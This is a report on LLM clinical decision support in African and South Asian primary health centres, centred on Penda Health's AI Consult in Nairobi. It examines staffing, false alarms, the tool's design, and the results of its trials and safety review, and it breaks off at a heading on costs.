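# AI assistants in low-resource primary health centres: workflow, oversight and accountability

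## Clinics with few staff and the AI tools they use

A primary health centre is the clinic where people go first when they fall ill. In much of Africa and South Asia, nurses or other clinicians without medical degrees run these centres, often with no doctor on site. Companies, governments and researchers have begun to give them software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). Some tools check clinicians' notes for danger signs and errors. Others search health data for signs of an outbreak, or track people with high blood pressure or diabetes from one visit to the next. Many of the newest tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, which can read notes in ordinary language and write replies. The best-documented cases come from Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, India and Rwanda.

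Each of these tools produces flags, which are requests for a person to look at a patient, a record or a cluster of cases. Every flag takes up staff time, which *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) calls "arguably the scarcest resource" in clinics of this kind. The paper also notes that clinicians have to review each recommendation and then approve or reject it, but installing a tool does not guarantee that anyone will do this. *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from several countries that clinicians use such systems far less than their promoters expected.

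### The working day

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In Kenya, much of the gap is filled by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and diagnose and prescribe on their own. But Kenya's Ministry of Health, in its *Kenya Health Facility Census Report* (2023), recorded a clinical officer at only 38% of dispensaries (the lowest level of clinic), compared with a nurse at 80% and a doctor at 8%. At health centres, one level up, 74% had a clinical officer. Researchers visited 144 dispensaries and health centres in 2023 for *Childhood Cancer Awareness Program in Bungoma County, Kenya*, and found a nurse in charge of 89% of them.

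Health workers on a clinic's staff list are often absent. *Human resource challenges in health systems* (Sheffel, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) pooled surveys of nearly 9,000 facilities in ten African countries, carried out between 2013 and 2019. Half of the health centres and health posts had one clinician or none, counting doctors, clinical officers, nurses and midwives. When surveyors arrived unannounced, 35% of the workers due on shift were absent, nearly all of them with permission because they were on leave, at a training course or out in the villages. Allowing for absence raised the share of clinics with one clinician or none from 50% to 64% overall, and from 33% to 64% in Kenya. If a procedure sends every flag to "the clinical officer", on many days that person will not be there to receive it. Nigeria had the fewest clinicians per clinic, with one or none at 88% of these clinics,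 although that count leaves out the community health extension workers, who have about three years of training and see patients in many of them.

Workload depends on the clinic and the hour, and not all staff are rushed all day. Sheffel and colleagues put the average at 12.5 outpatients per health worker per day, with 23 in Kenya and fewer than three in Nigeria. In 43% of facilities, each worker saw fewer than five. For *Does high workload reduce the quality of healthcare?*, fieldworkers in rural Senegal posed as patients and counted the people ahead of them. The average was five, but nobody was waiting in 15% of visits, and in the busiest 2% there were between 21 and 49. In the rural Indian villages of *Two Indias*, the average provider spent only 40% of a six-hour day with patients, though public doctors had heavier loads. Staff who have time to read an AI assistant's flags on a quiet afternoon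 may leave them unread on a crowded morning.

Consultations are short. *Wait and consult times for primary healthcare services in central Mozambique*, a study that timed over 8,000 patients, found that outpatient consultations averaged five minutes and about nine in ten ended within ten. The median was 11 minutes in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which took place in a private urban chain of Nairobi clinics with regular audits. A warning that takes two minutes to read and consider would use 40% of a five-minute consultation and less than a fifth of an 11-minute one.

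Many small clinics also lack diagnostic tests. In the Kenyan census, only 36% of dispensaries offered laboratory services, compared with 79% of health centres. Nearly all the dispensaries with laboratory services could test for malaria or pregnancy, but only about a third could run a full blood count or a sputum test for tuberculosis. Most dispensaries had no oxygen supply and no pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Where tests are missing, providers diagnose from symptoms, as *Evaluating the gap in rapid diagnostic testing* describes for Kenya, or send patients elsewhere for testing. A rural health unit in the Philippines, the subject of *Formal compliance versus functional access to diagnostics*, sends patients elsewhere for nine of the 15 tests it has to provide. Each round trip costs the patient about US$12 in fares and involves one to two and a half hours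 of travel. The shortage of tests leaves an AI tool with less information to work from and the clinician with fewer ways to check its advice.

Software also needs power, a signal and data. According to WHO's *Electricity in health-care facilities*, 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. In Kenya's own figures, 89% of facilities reported a reliable power source and 84% a mobile signal, though only 41% had back-up power. Electronic records are less common there. Kenya's Ministry of Health reports that 69% of facilities had no electronic record system, and many of the systems in use covered a single programme. That leaves roughly one facility in five, hospitals included, with a system that covers the whole visit. Elsewhere the nurse keeps paper registers, usually without a clerk's help. None of the 80 public clinics across five countries in *The burden of recording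 and reporting health data* had dedicated health-information staff.

Finally, these clinics lack senior advice, the gap AI tools are most directly meant to fill. Kenya's Ministry of Health, in its *Quality of Care Health Facility Assessment* (2025), reported that 91% of facilities had received an outside supervision visit in the previous 12 months. But such visits are little help when a feverish child needs treatment that day, and clinical officers often make difficult decisions with nobody to ask. Good advice could help. When Sheffel and colleagues tested health workers on standard written cases, the average worker gave both the right diagnosis and the right treatment in 56% of them. The figure was 74% in Kenya and 35% in Nigeria.

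### Three jobs for the software

The first job is to check one patient's symptoms and treatment. The tool uses whatever the clinician has entered about this visit: age, complaints, temperature, test results, the diagnosis and the prescription. It then returns a comment on that patient. AI Consult, a checker inside the Nairobi chain's electronic medical record (EMR, the clinic's computer record of visits, tests and prescriptions), adds a colour, which is green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The clinician in the room has to act within minutes, before the patient leaves, possibly with the wrong tablets. Such software is usually called decision support because it advises and leaves the decision to the clinician, who can override a flag by not following it.

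Looking for unusual clusters of illness is a different sort of work, since a cluster can be unusual even when no single patient is. The tools use weekly counts of fever or diarrhoea from each clinic, laboratory results and sometimes news reports to signal when a place has more cases than expected for the season. Before anyone sends out a response team, a person has to check whether the cases are real and connected, a step known as verification. This can take hours or days, during which an outbreak may spread. The person responsible usually works in a district health office, but clinic staff get the call asking whether they are really seeing these cases. *Artificial intelligence in rural healthcare in India* (Baranwal, Amrita and colleagues, 2026) lists epidemic prediction among the possible uses of AI in the Indian countryside, where as many as 80% of specialist posts at community and primary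 health centres are vacant.

The third job is to keep track of people with chronic disease. A tool reads each person's history over months (blood pressure, blood sugar, refills, appointments) and lists people who have stopped coming or whose readings stay high despite treatment. A dangerously high reading needs attention the same day, but other cases can wait days or weeks. The work falls to a nurse, or to a community health worker, who has less training and phones or visits the patient at home. Whether the list helps depends on what the clinic can offer the people on it. More than half of Kenyan dispensaries lacked metformin, the usual first tablet for type 2 diabetes, and more than half lacked insulin. *Implementation of the World Health Organization's Package of Essential Noncommunicable Disease Interventions* describes a survey-based comparison of twelve low- and middle-income countries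 in which scores for essential chronic-disease medicines ranged from 13.5% to 51%, against a benchmark of 80%.

In a clinic with one nurse on duty, flags from all three kinds of tool can land on the same person.

### Missed cases and false alarms

An AI tool can miss a real problem (a false negative) or flag one that isn't there (a false positive). The positive predictive value is the share of flags that point to a real problem, and it is often much lower than people expect from a tool that sounds accurate.

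Suppose an AI tool screens 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a dangerous condition. If it catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, it flags 9 patients with the condition, misses one, and flags 99 patients who don't have it. Only 9 of the 108 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is 8.3%. Eleven flags in twelve are false alarms because far more patients are without the condition than with it.

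Most tools of this kind work with a threshold, a level of suspicion above which they raise a flag, and whoever sets up the tool can move it. Say a stricter threshold catches 70% of the sick patients and wrongly flags only 2% of the others:

| Per 1,000 patients | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 108 | 27 |
| Right flags | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | 99 | 20 |
| Missed cases | 1 | 3 |
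| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 26% |

With the stricter setting, the clinic gets 79 fewer false alarms but misses two more patients. That trade-off is terrible for an infection that can kill within a day, but it may be good for a slow disease that the next visit would pick up anyway.

The burden of false alarms depends heavily on whether the clinic has a cheap test available. At the Kenyan average of 23 patients a day, one clinician sees 1,000 people in about two months. At the original threshold, the tool would flag two or three patients a day, and about one flag a week would be correct. If each flag took two minutes to check, the checks would take less than four hours over the two months, which most clinics could manage. If the only way to check a flag were to send the patient to a hospital, the tool would cause 99 unnecessary journeys, and about half of Kenyan facilities have no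 access to a working ambulance.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is among the patients. Where 100 people in 1,000 have it, perhaps in a hospital ward, the same tool raises 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, giving a predictive value of 50%. A figure from a hospital is therefore of little use to a village clinic. A predictive value of 8.3% is still informative, because a flag raises the patient's chance of having the condition from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12. For a patient without a flag, the chance falls to 1 in 892.

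All of this assumes that staff respond sensibly to the tool, which two well-known problems, alert fatigue and automation bias, can prevent. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore flags after too many unhelpful ones. A nurse who has dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss the twelfth flag even though it is correct. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can lead a clinician to follow a wrong recommendation or to be less careful when no flag appears, so the one missed patient in the example might go home untreated. A stricter threshold for flagging should reduce alert fatigue, but it increases the number of sick patients the tool does not flag.

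### Having a task, being accountable and being liable

Responsibility when something goes wrong can mean a task, accountability or liability. A task is a piece of work, such as opening the list of flags every morning. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and someone who never opens the list can still be accountable. Liability is a duty, created by law, to compensate for harm or face a penalty. For example, a clinic manager might tell a nurse to read the list by nine o'clock. One morning forty patients are waiting, and the nurse does not read a warning about a sick child. The nurse had the task. The manager, who added it to a full morning and arranged no cover, may have to explain that decision to the district health office. A court might hold the clinic's owner, the nurse, the company that sold the software, or nobody liable.

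## How a background checker was fitted into consultations in Nairobi

AI Consult belongs to Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. The clinics are open day and night, have on-site laboratories and pharmacies, and together receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers handle most consultations. Since 2017 they have typed their notes into a cloud-based EMR, and every version of Penda's decision support has run inside it.

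In a pitch for its early software, Penda Health cited a Ministry of Health estimate that only about 40% of care in Kenya follows clinical guidelines. Writing as Penda's chief medical officer in *Bridging the implementation gap*, Korom gives the example of childhood diarrhoea. The best treatment is oral rehydration solution and zinc, but many clinicians are quick to prescribe antibiotics.

Penda first tried to address the problem in 2019 and 2020 by adding fixed decision trees, which used no AI, to the EMR. These brought up reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from 40% to over 90%. However, the 40% is the national baseline, and Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came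 from the reminders. The reminders also covered only the conditions for which somebody had written a rule, while a clinical officer may see a newborn, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain in the same morning.

### A button that clinicians had to press

An LLM can comment on almost any case without a rule written for it. Penda released the first version of AI Consult in February 2024, using a GPT-4 model from OpenAI. The clinician clicked a button in the EMR and chose a type of advice, and the model returned written comments on the visit so far. One option gave several paragraphs, with some teaching. Penda added another that gave a single paragraph of practical steps, after clinicians complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic. Other options gave a treatment plan and, from September, feedback on the notes. Penda's quality team checked 100 of the early replies and judged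 none harmful, though a larger review by a panel of doctors later found some harmful advice.

Many clinicians did not press the AI Consult button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%) between July and September 2024. In July the share ranged from 29% at the Zimmerman clinic to 54% at Kawangware. By September it had reached 81% at Kangemi but only 41% at Umoja 2, although both clinics had the same software and employer.

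Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) investigated the reasons in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Most of the researchers worked for PATH, a global health nonprofit, and two for Penda. They analysed eight months of system logs and drew on interviews and group discussions with 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. Use had started at 4% of visits in February, when some clinicians doubted the tool would add anything or feared it would replace them. Repeated training and help from colleagues persuaded many of them. Thirteen said AI Consult saved them time they used to spend seeking a second opinion, which had often meant walking from room to room to find a colleague. Nine thought it made consultations longer.

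Clinicians wanted short answers. The one-paragraph option accounted for 61% of all requests and the long one for 15%. They also wanted answers that suited a Kenyan clinic. Some complained of advice to use drugs not sold in the country or tests their clinic could not do. Four described mistakes about medicines, such as treating a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

Clinicians gave a thumbs up in 99.5% of their ratings, but they rated only 31% of the replies, and the ratings could not cover consultations in which they had not asked for advice. Some used the tool only for complex or unclear cases, and others only occasionally, to confirm a decision. Using it selectively is a sensible way to save time, but a clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to consult it. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that developers should look for alternatives to a tool that works only on request.

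### What happens when a clinician leaves a field

Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. For example, in a case that Korom and colleagues reproduce, a mother brought in a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. The clinical officer typed up the history and examination, ordered a stool test, which found no parasites, and recorded a diagnosis of gastroenteritis. The treatment plan listed rehydration salts, zinc and the antibiotic metronidazole.

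Five fields in the EMR trigger the check: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the clinician finishes typing in one of them and moves elsewhere, the EMR sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, without the patient's name or other identifiers. It also sends standing instructions that Penda has written, which describe the clinics and the diseases common in Kenya, summarise the relevant guidelines, and give examples of problems that warrant each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action for the clinician to consider, on average in under three seconds.

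Green appears as a tick and needs no response. Yellow appears as a ringing bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The child's prescription came back red because metronidazole does not help in uncomplicated gastroenteritis, and the suggested action was to stop it. The clinical officer removed the drug and kept the salts and the zinc.

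The clinician could also have acknowledged the pop-up and left the prescription as it was. A red flag forces a pause, but nobody else has to approve an override. If the clinician changes something, the check runs again and returns a new colour.

Yellow flags can matter too. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow flag pointed to his fast heart rate. She could have ignored the flag without clicking anything, but she listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. This is a single case, and she remembers it because it went well. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, and she finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

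The model receives only what the clinician types, so it cannot account for signs such as a heart murmur or limpness in a child unless the clinician records them. Privacy also depends partly on what clinicians type. Penda trains them to leave names out of free-text notes, and its data team found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000 notes it prepared for research.

### Timing, loops and thresholds

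Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to call the patient back to change it. Penda then moved the check to the moment when the clinician leaves a field, but this gave earlier advice only to clinicians who typed during the consultation. Some were used to writing up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have the tablets. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which Korom and colleagues call a major change in working habits for some.

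Acknowledging one red-flag pop-up could also trigger another. If a flag about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was writing the clinical notes, the clinician had to click out of the notes to acknowledge it. The EMR treated that click as a sign that the notes were finished and sent the incomplete text for checking, which could produce another red flag about details the clinician had not yet typed. Engineers fixed this by changing the rules so that acknowledging a flag no longer started a new check.

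The hardest choice was how much to flag. An LLM of this kind has no threshold setting, so Penda adjusted how readily it flagged problems by rewriting its instructions and the examples in them. In early tests, the tool raised too many red flags for gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all and recording the answers would have changed how Penda's clinicians worked, so Penda chose a more lenient standard. Penda remained strict about missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. The standard also had to fit the clinics' usual practice. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool at first flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

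An early design showed nothing when the model found no fault, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The green tick solved this problem. After the launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that replies had become slow because many clinicians were using the system at once. Engineers rewrote the code to speed it up. Penda also chose the model partly for speed, judging that advice from a slower model, even if somewhat better, would too often arrive after the clinician had made a decision.

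Some complaints continued after this work. Clinicians reported red flags for an "incomplete" plan when they had given a single immediate dose, and for injections when they had recorded that the patient could not keep tablets down. One said that the recommended approach to treatment kept changing.

### Fewer errors on paper

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. Korom and colleagues compared the 57 clinicians who had it with the 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in their paper add up to only 39,579. Two digits were probably swapped, since the paper gives 20,589 visits for the group with AI Consult and OpenAI gives 20,859.

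To measure quality, the researchers drew 5,666 visits at random and gave the notes to 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya. The doctors did not know that the study concerned an AI tool, or which clinicians had one. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, investigations (the tests ordered), diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period of the study, from 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the paper's reported reductions and numbers of errors avoided.

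| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) |

There was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits with AI Consult, and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Even so, the doctors found a treatment error in about half the visits where the clinician had the tool. The result for investigations is the weakest of the four and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual clinicians.

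The doctors rated visits from the clinicians' notes, which makes the results harder to interpret. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error. Because they did not know who had the tool, their disagreement would tend to obscure a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one. A more serious problem is that AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about vomiting but did not write down the answer could score badly on history-taking, so part of the 32% may reflect better record-keeping. The treatment result is harder to explain that way. The doctors found inappropriate medicines in 52% of visits with AI Consult and 59% without. A longer note does not change which drug was prescribed, though it may make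 a doubtful prescription look better justified.

Clinicians with AI Consult also took longer over each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for the others, and the gap was widest in visits where the check ran many times. In the later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, however, the median was the same in both groups. An extra three minutes per patient would be a heavy burden in a crowded clinic, so it matters which of these results would hold elsewhere.

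The study team came from Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI. OpenAI sells the model that AI Consult uses. It also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect against some kinds of bias. The team published its analysis code, but outsiders cannot check the raw data because of patient privacy.

### Getting clinicians to act on red flags

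In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult often acknowledged a red flag and carried on. Penda knew this because it also ran the check silently for clinicians without the tool and compared the share of visits in each group that ended with a result still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start this was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made hardly any difference.

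Penda's managers reviewed the red flags, decided that most were sound, and began what they called active deployment in March. In each clinic they chose a respected colleague to explain the tool and coach others every week. Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red flag and the patient's care had improved. Managers tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate and told them how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many. They also publicly recognised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

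The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group in the first month, a difference too uncertain to count as an effect, and 13% lower in the main period. Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda also spent the first month fixing slow replies and adjusting the instructions, and the red pop-ups did not always appear early on. Coaching also did not work for everyone, as the clinicians who left the most flags unresolved slipped back towards the end. In the later trial, Penda's clinics added no incentives to use the tool.

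Pressing clinicians to clear red flags makes sense only if the flags point to real problems. For diagnosis, they did so fairly well. The doctors found an error in 46% of visits where the last result was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For investigations, the colour had no clear relation to errors. Even for diagnosis and treatment, a green result did not rule out an error.

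Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first result in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning. They may have been learning better medicine, or learning which details a note needs to avoid a red result. Managers were watching the red rate, so clinicians had reason to learn both. First results for treatment were also red less often, which suggests that the drop did not come only from fuller histories.

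In an anonymous survey of clinicians in the AI group, all 36 who replied said that AI Consult had improved their care. Another 21 did not reply.

### What a clinic needs before it can copy this

Obong'o and colleagues list the preconditions: reliable electricity, enough laptops or tablets, a good internet connection and a plan for when any of these fails. Even at Penda, which is better equipped than most Kenyan clinics, the network sometimes dropped and clinicians had to wait for answers or do without them. The model also needs digital records of the vital signs, history, examination, test results and prescriptions, entered while the patient is still there. An EMR that holds only a diagnosis and a payment gives it almost nothing to check. Most Kenyan facilities have no electronic records, so they would have to change how they document every visit before they could run such a checker.

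Penda also had people to look after the tool. Its quality team wrote and tested the instructions, its IT staff and the EMR supplier repaired the software, and its managers had the data to see who was ignoring red flags. A dispensary with one nurse has none of these people on site, so a district office, a ministry or a supplier would have to do this work.

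## What Nairobi clinicians did with the warnings, and how patients fared

Penda's check of 100 early replies was too small to show how often version 1 of AI Consult gave dangerous advice. For their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues recruited 30 doctors licensed in Kenya to assess 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The doctors could compare the clinician's first notes with the AI's reply and the final notes. In every visit, the clinician had asked for the longest kind of reply, so the review does not show whether the shorter replies that most clinicians preferred were more or less safe.

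The doctors judged 99% of the AI's replies to be fully or mostly in line with Kenyan guidelines. In one case, a 25-year-old woman had a runny nose, and the AI flagged signs of anaemia in her blood count and suggested iron deficiency, which the clinician then added to the notes.

Fifty replies (3.4%) contained hallucinations, meaning invented or clinically inaccurate statements. Some treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although healthy people have slightly lower readings at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In another, the model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Most clinicians would spot the misread shorthand at once, but the oxygen mistake is easier to believe and could lead to a needless referral.

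Potentially harmful advice was more common than hallucination. The doctors found it in 115 replies (7.8%) and considered the safety concern major in 37 and minor in 78. Nearly half of the 115 recommended an unsuitable medicine, and about a third left out a dangerous condition that the clinician should have considered.

### Which advice reached the final notes

Clinicians included some or all of the harmful advice in their final notes in 67 of the 115 visits (58%). Penda's quality team checked these patients' follow-up records and any incident reports, and found that none had been harmed as a result.

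The clinicians' own first notes often contained risks too, such as an unsuitable medicine or a missed diagnosis. When asked directly, the doctors had a safety concern about the first notes in 547 of the 1,469 visits. Their answers to a later question, about whether the AI had reduced the initial risk, imply a higher count of 666, because they said there had been no initial risk in the other 803. After the clinician read the AI's reply, the risk disappeared in 67 visits and was partly reduced in 51. Together, these 118 visits are 22% of the 547, or 18% of the 666.

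Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. When the researchers reviewed the 37 major concerns again, they found that most were omissions. In some, the AI had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Such advice reaches the final notes if the clinician changes nothing, whereas helpful advice requires a change. The doctors' judgements also varied, and one doctor accounted for 10 of the 37 concerns.

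There is stronger evidence that clinicians tended to leave their notes unchanged. In 917 visits (62%), they changed nothing in response to the AI's advice, even though they had asked for it. In 420 visits, they went ahead with a plan that the doctors considered risky, and in 362 of those the AI had given helpful guidance. The review had no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same clinicians would have done without the tool.

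### A trial with nearly 10,000 patients

Agweyu and colleagues tested version 2, which checks every visit automatically, in a randomised trial at all 16 Penda clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because what a clinician learns from the AI in one visit can affect the next. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

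The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event.

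Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial gives no clear evidence of a difference in either direction.

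The raw and adjusted figures can disagree because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman treated 1,088 of the patients with AI and 401 of those without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where patients are sicker | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
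| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In each clinic, failures are a quarter less common with AI. They look more common with AI in the combined figures only because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with sicker people. Something similar probably happened at Penda, where the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. These estimates are not independent, though, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average.

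The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares patients within the same clinic. It equates to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda's earlier study of version 2 also slightly favoured AI. Korom and colleagues report that 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant either, and about 60% of patients had not answered the follow-up call.

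The two groups in the trial may also have been more alike than intended. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI may well have just spent 11 weeks using it. Any lessons they remembered would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

### Small benefits and rare harms

The researchers planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from software whose advice clinicians can ignore. Co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients would recover whatever the clinician did. Better decisions might therefore prevent only a few failures. In Michigan Public's report, co-author Bilal Mateen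 estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it.

Rare harm is even harder to detect. The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths). Independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. In the main analysis, 14 patients with AI and 17 without it were admitted or died. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling.

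If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no such case among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean 200 people harmed annually. The trial also left out patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom bad advice could be most dangerous. Finding harm this rare would require monitoring in everyday use, and Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the tool was outside its scope.

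Patients can also be harmed when nobody acts on a correct warning. According to *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, an article on the news site iAfrica, following the AI's alerts might have prevented two deaths during Penda's earlier study. The check also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so those who treated these patients may never have seen the alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case in that study in which the AI's advice caused harm.

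### A thousand red flags

To examine how clinicians used the AI's advice, the panel in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,000 red flags. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a combined 92%. It was neutral about 40 and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716 (71.6%).

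Refusals account for less than a third of the unjustified responses. Even if the panel objected to all 232 refusals, clinicians followed the advice at least in part in the other 484 unjustified responses. Most of those must have been partial, since clinicians complied fully in only 195 cases. A clinician might, for example, correct a dose but keep an antibiotic that the patient did not need. If a log recorded only whether the clinician changed something after a red flag, that case would look like a success.

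In this sample, good advice that the clinician did not fully use was a more common problem than the AI's mistakes, which clinician review of every piece of advice is supposed to protect patients from. The 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations are too few to judge how well clinicians catch bad advice. The sample consists only of red flags, so it does not cover missed cases.

The trial also does not show why clinicians responded as they did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who leave a red flag unresolved may not have seen it, not have read it, or have decided against the advice. Better software might help clinicians notice the flags, and shorter messages might help get them read, but a clinician who disagrees needs to discuss the case with a colleague. Cost may also matter, because patients paid cash in about 44% of visits in Penda's earlier study, and some may have turned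 down a test or medicine they could not afford.

The panel judged the responses from written records, which may not mention a patient's refusal or something the clinician saw in the room. Its members also had to read the AI's advice to judge the response to it, which may have made them more inclined to agree with the advice. But these problems would have to be severe to account for 716 unjustified responses in 1,000.

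Penda did not press clinicians to follow the advice during the trial, as it had in the earlier study. The result therefore applies to a tool that clinicians are free to use as they like, and a clinic that coached its staff might see a larger effect.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. Some of that improvement may come from the AI's own wording, since clinicians could copy its suggestions into the EMR.

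Particular decisions about patients changed much less, as these counts from Agweyu and colleagues show:

| Decision | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics prescribed for a fever of 38°C or more | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Antimalarials prescribed after a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
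| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| Diabetes test for patients at risk | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and some of the groups are too small to detect anything but a large effect. The figures for blood pressure and diabetes come from larger samples and show no sign of improvement. In both groups, clinicians tested only about one in 18 of the patients they had identified as at risk of diabetes. The AI could comment on a missing test, but someone still had to order it and the patient had to agree to it.

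The panel's ratings and these counts are consistent, because the ratings cover every kind of illness while the table covers a handful of common decisions, some of them shaped by strong habits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing antibiotics for fever is one such habit. Still, the counts are a reason not to assume that patients with better-rated treatment plans were treated differently.

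### Time and money

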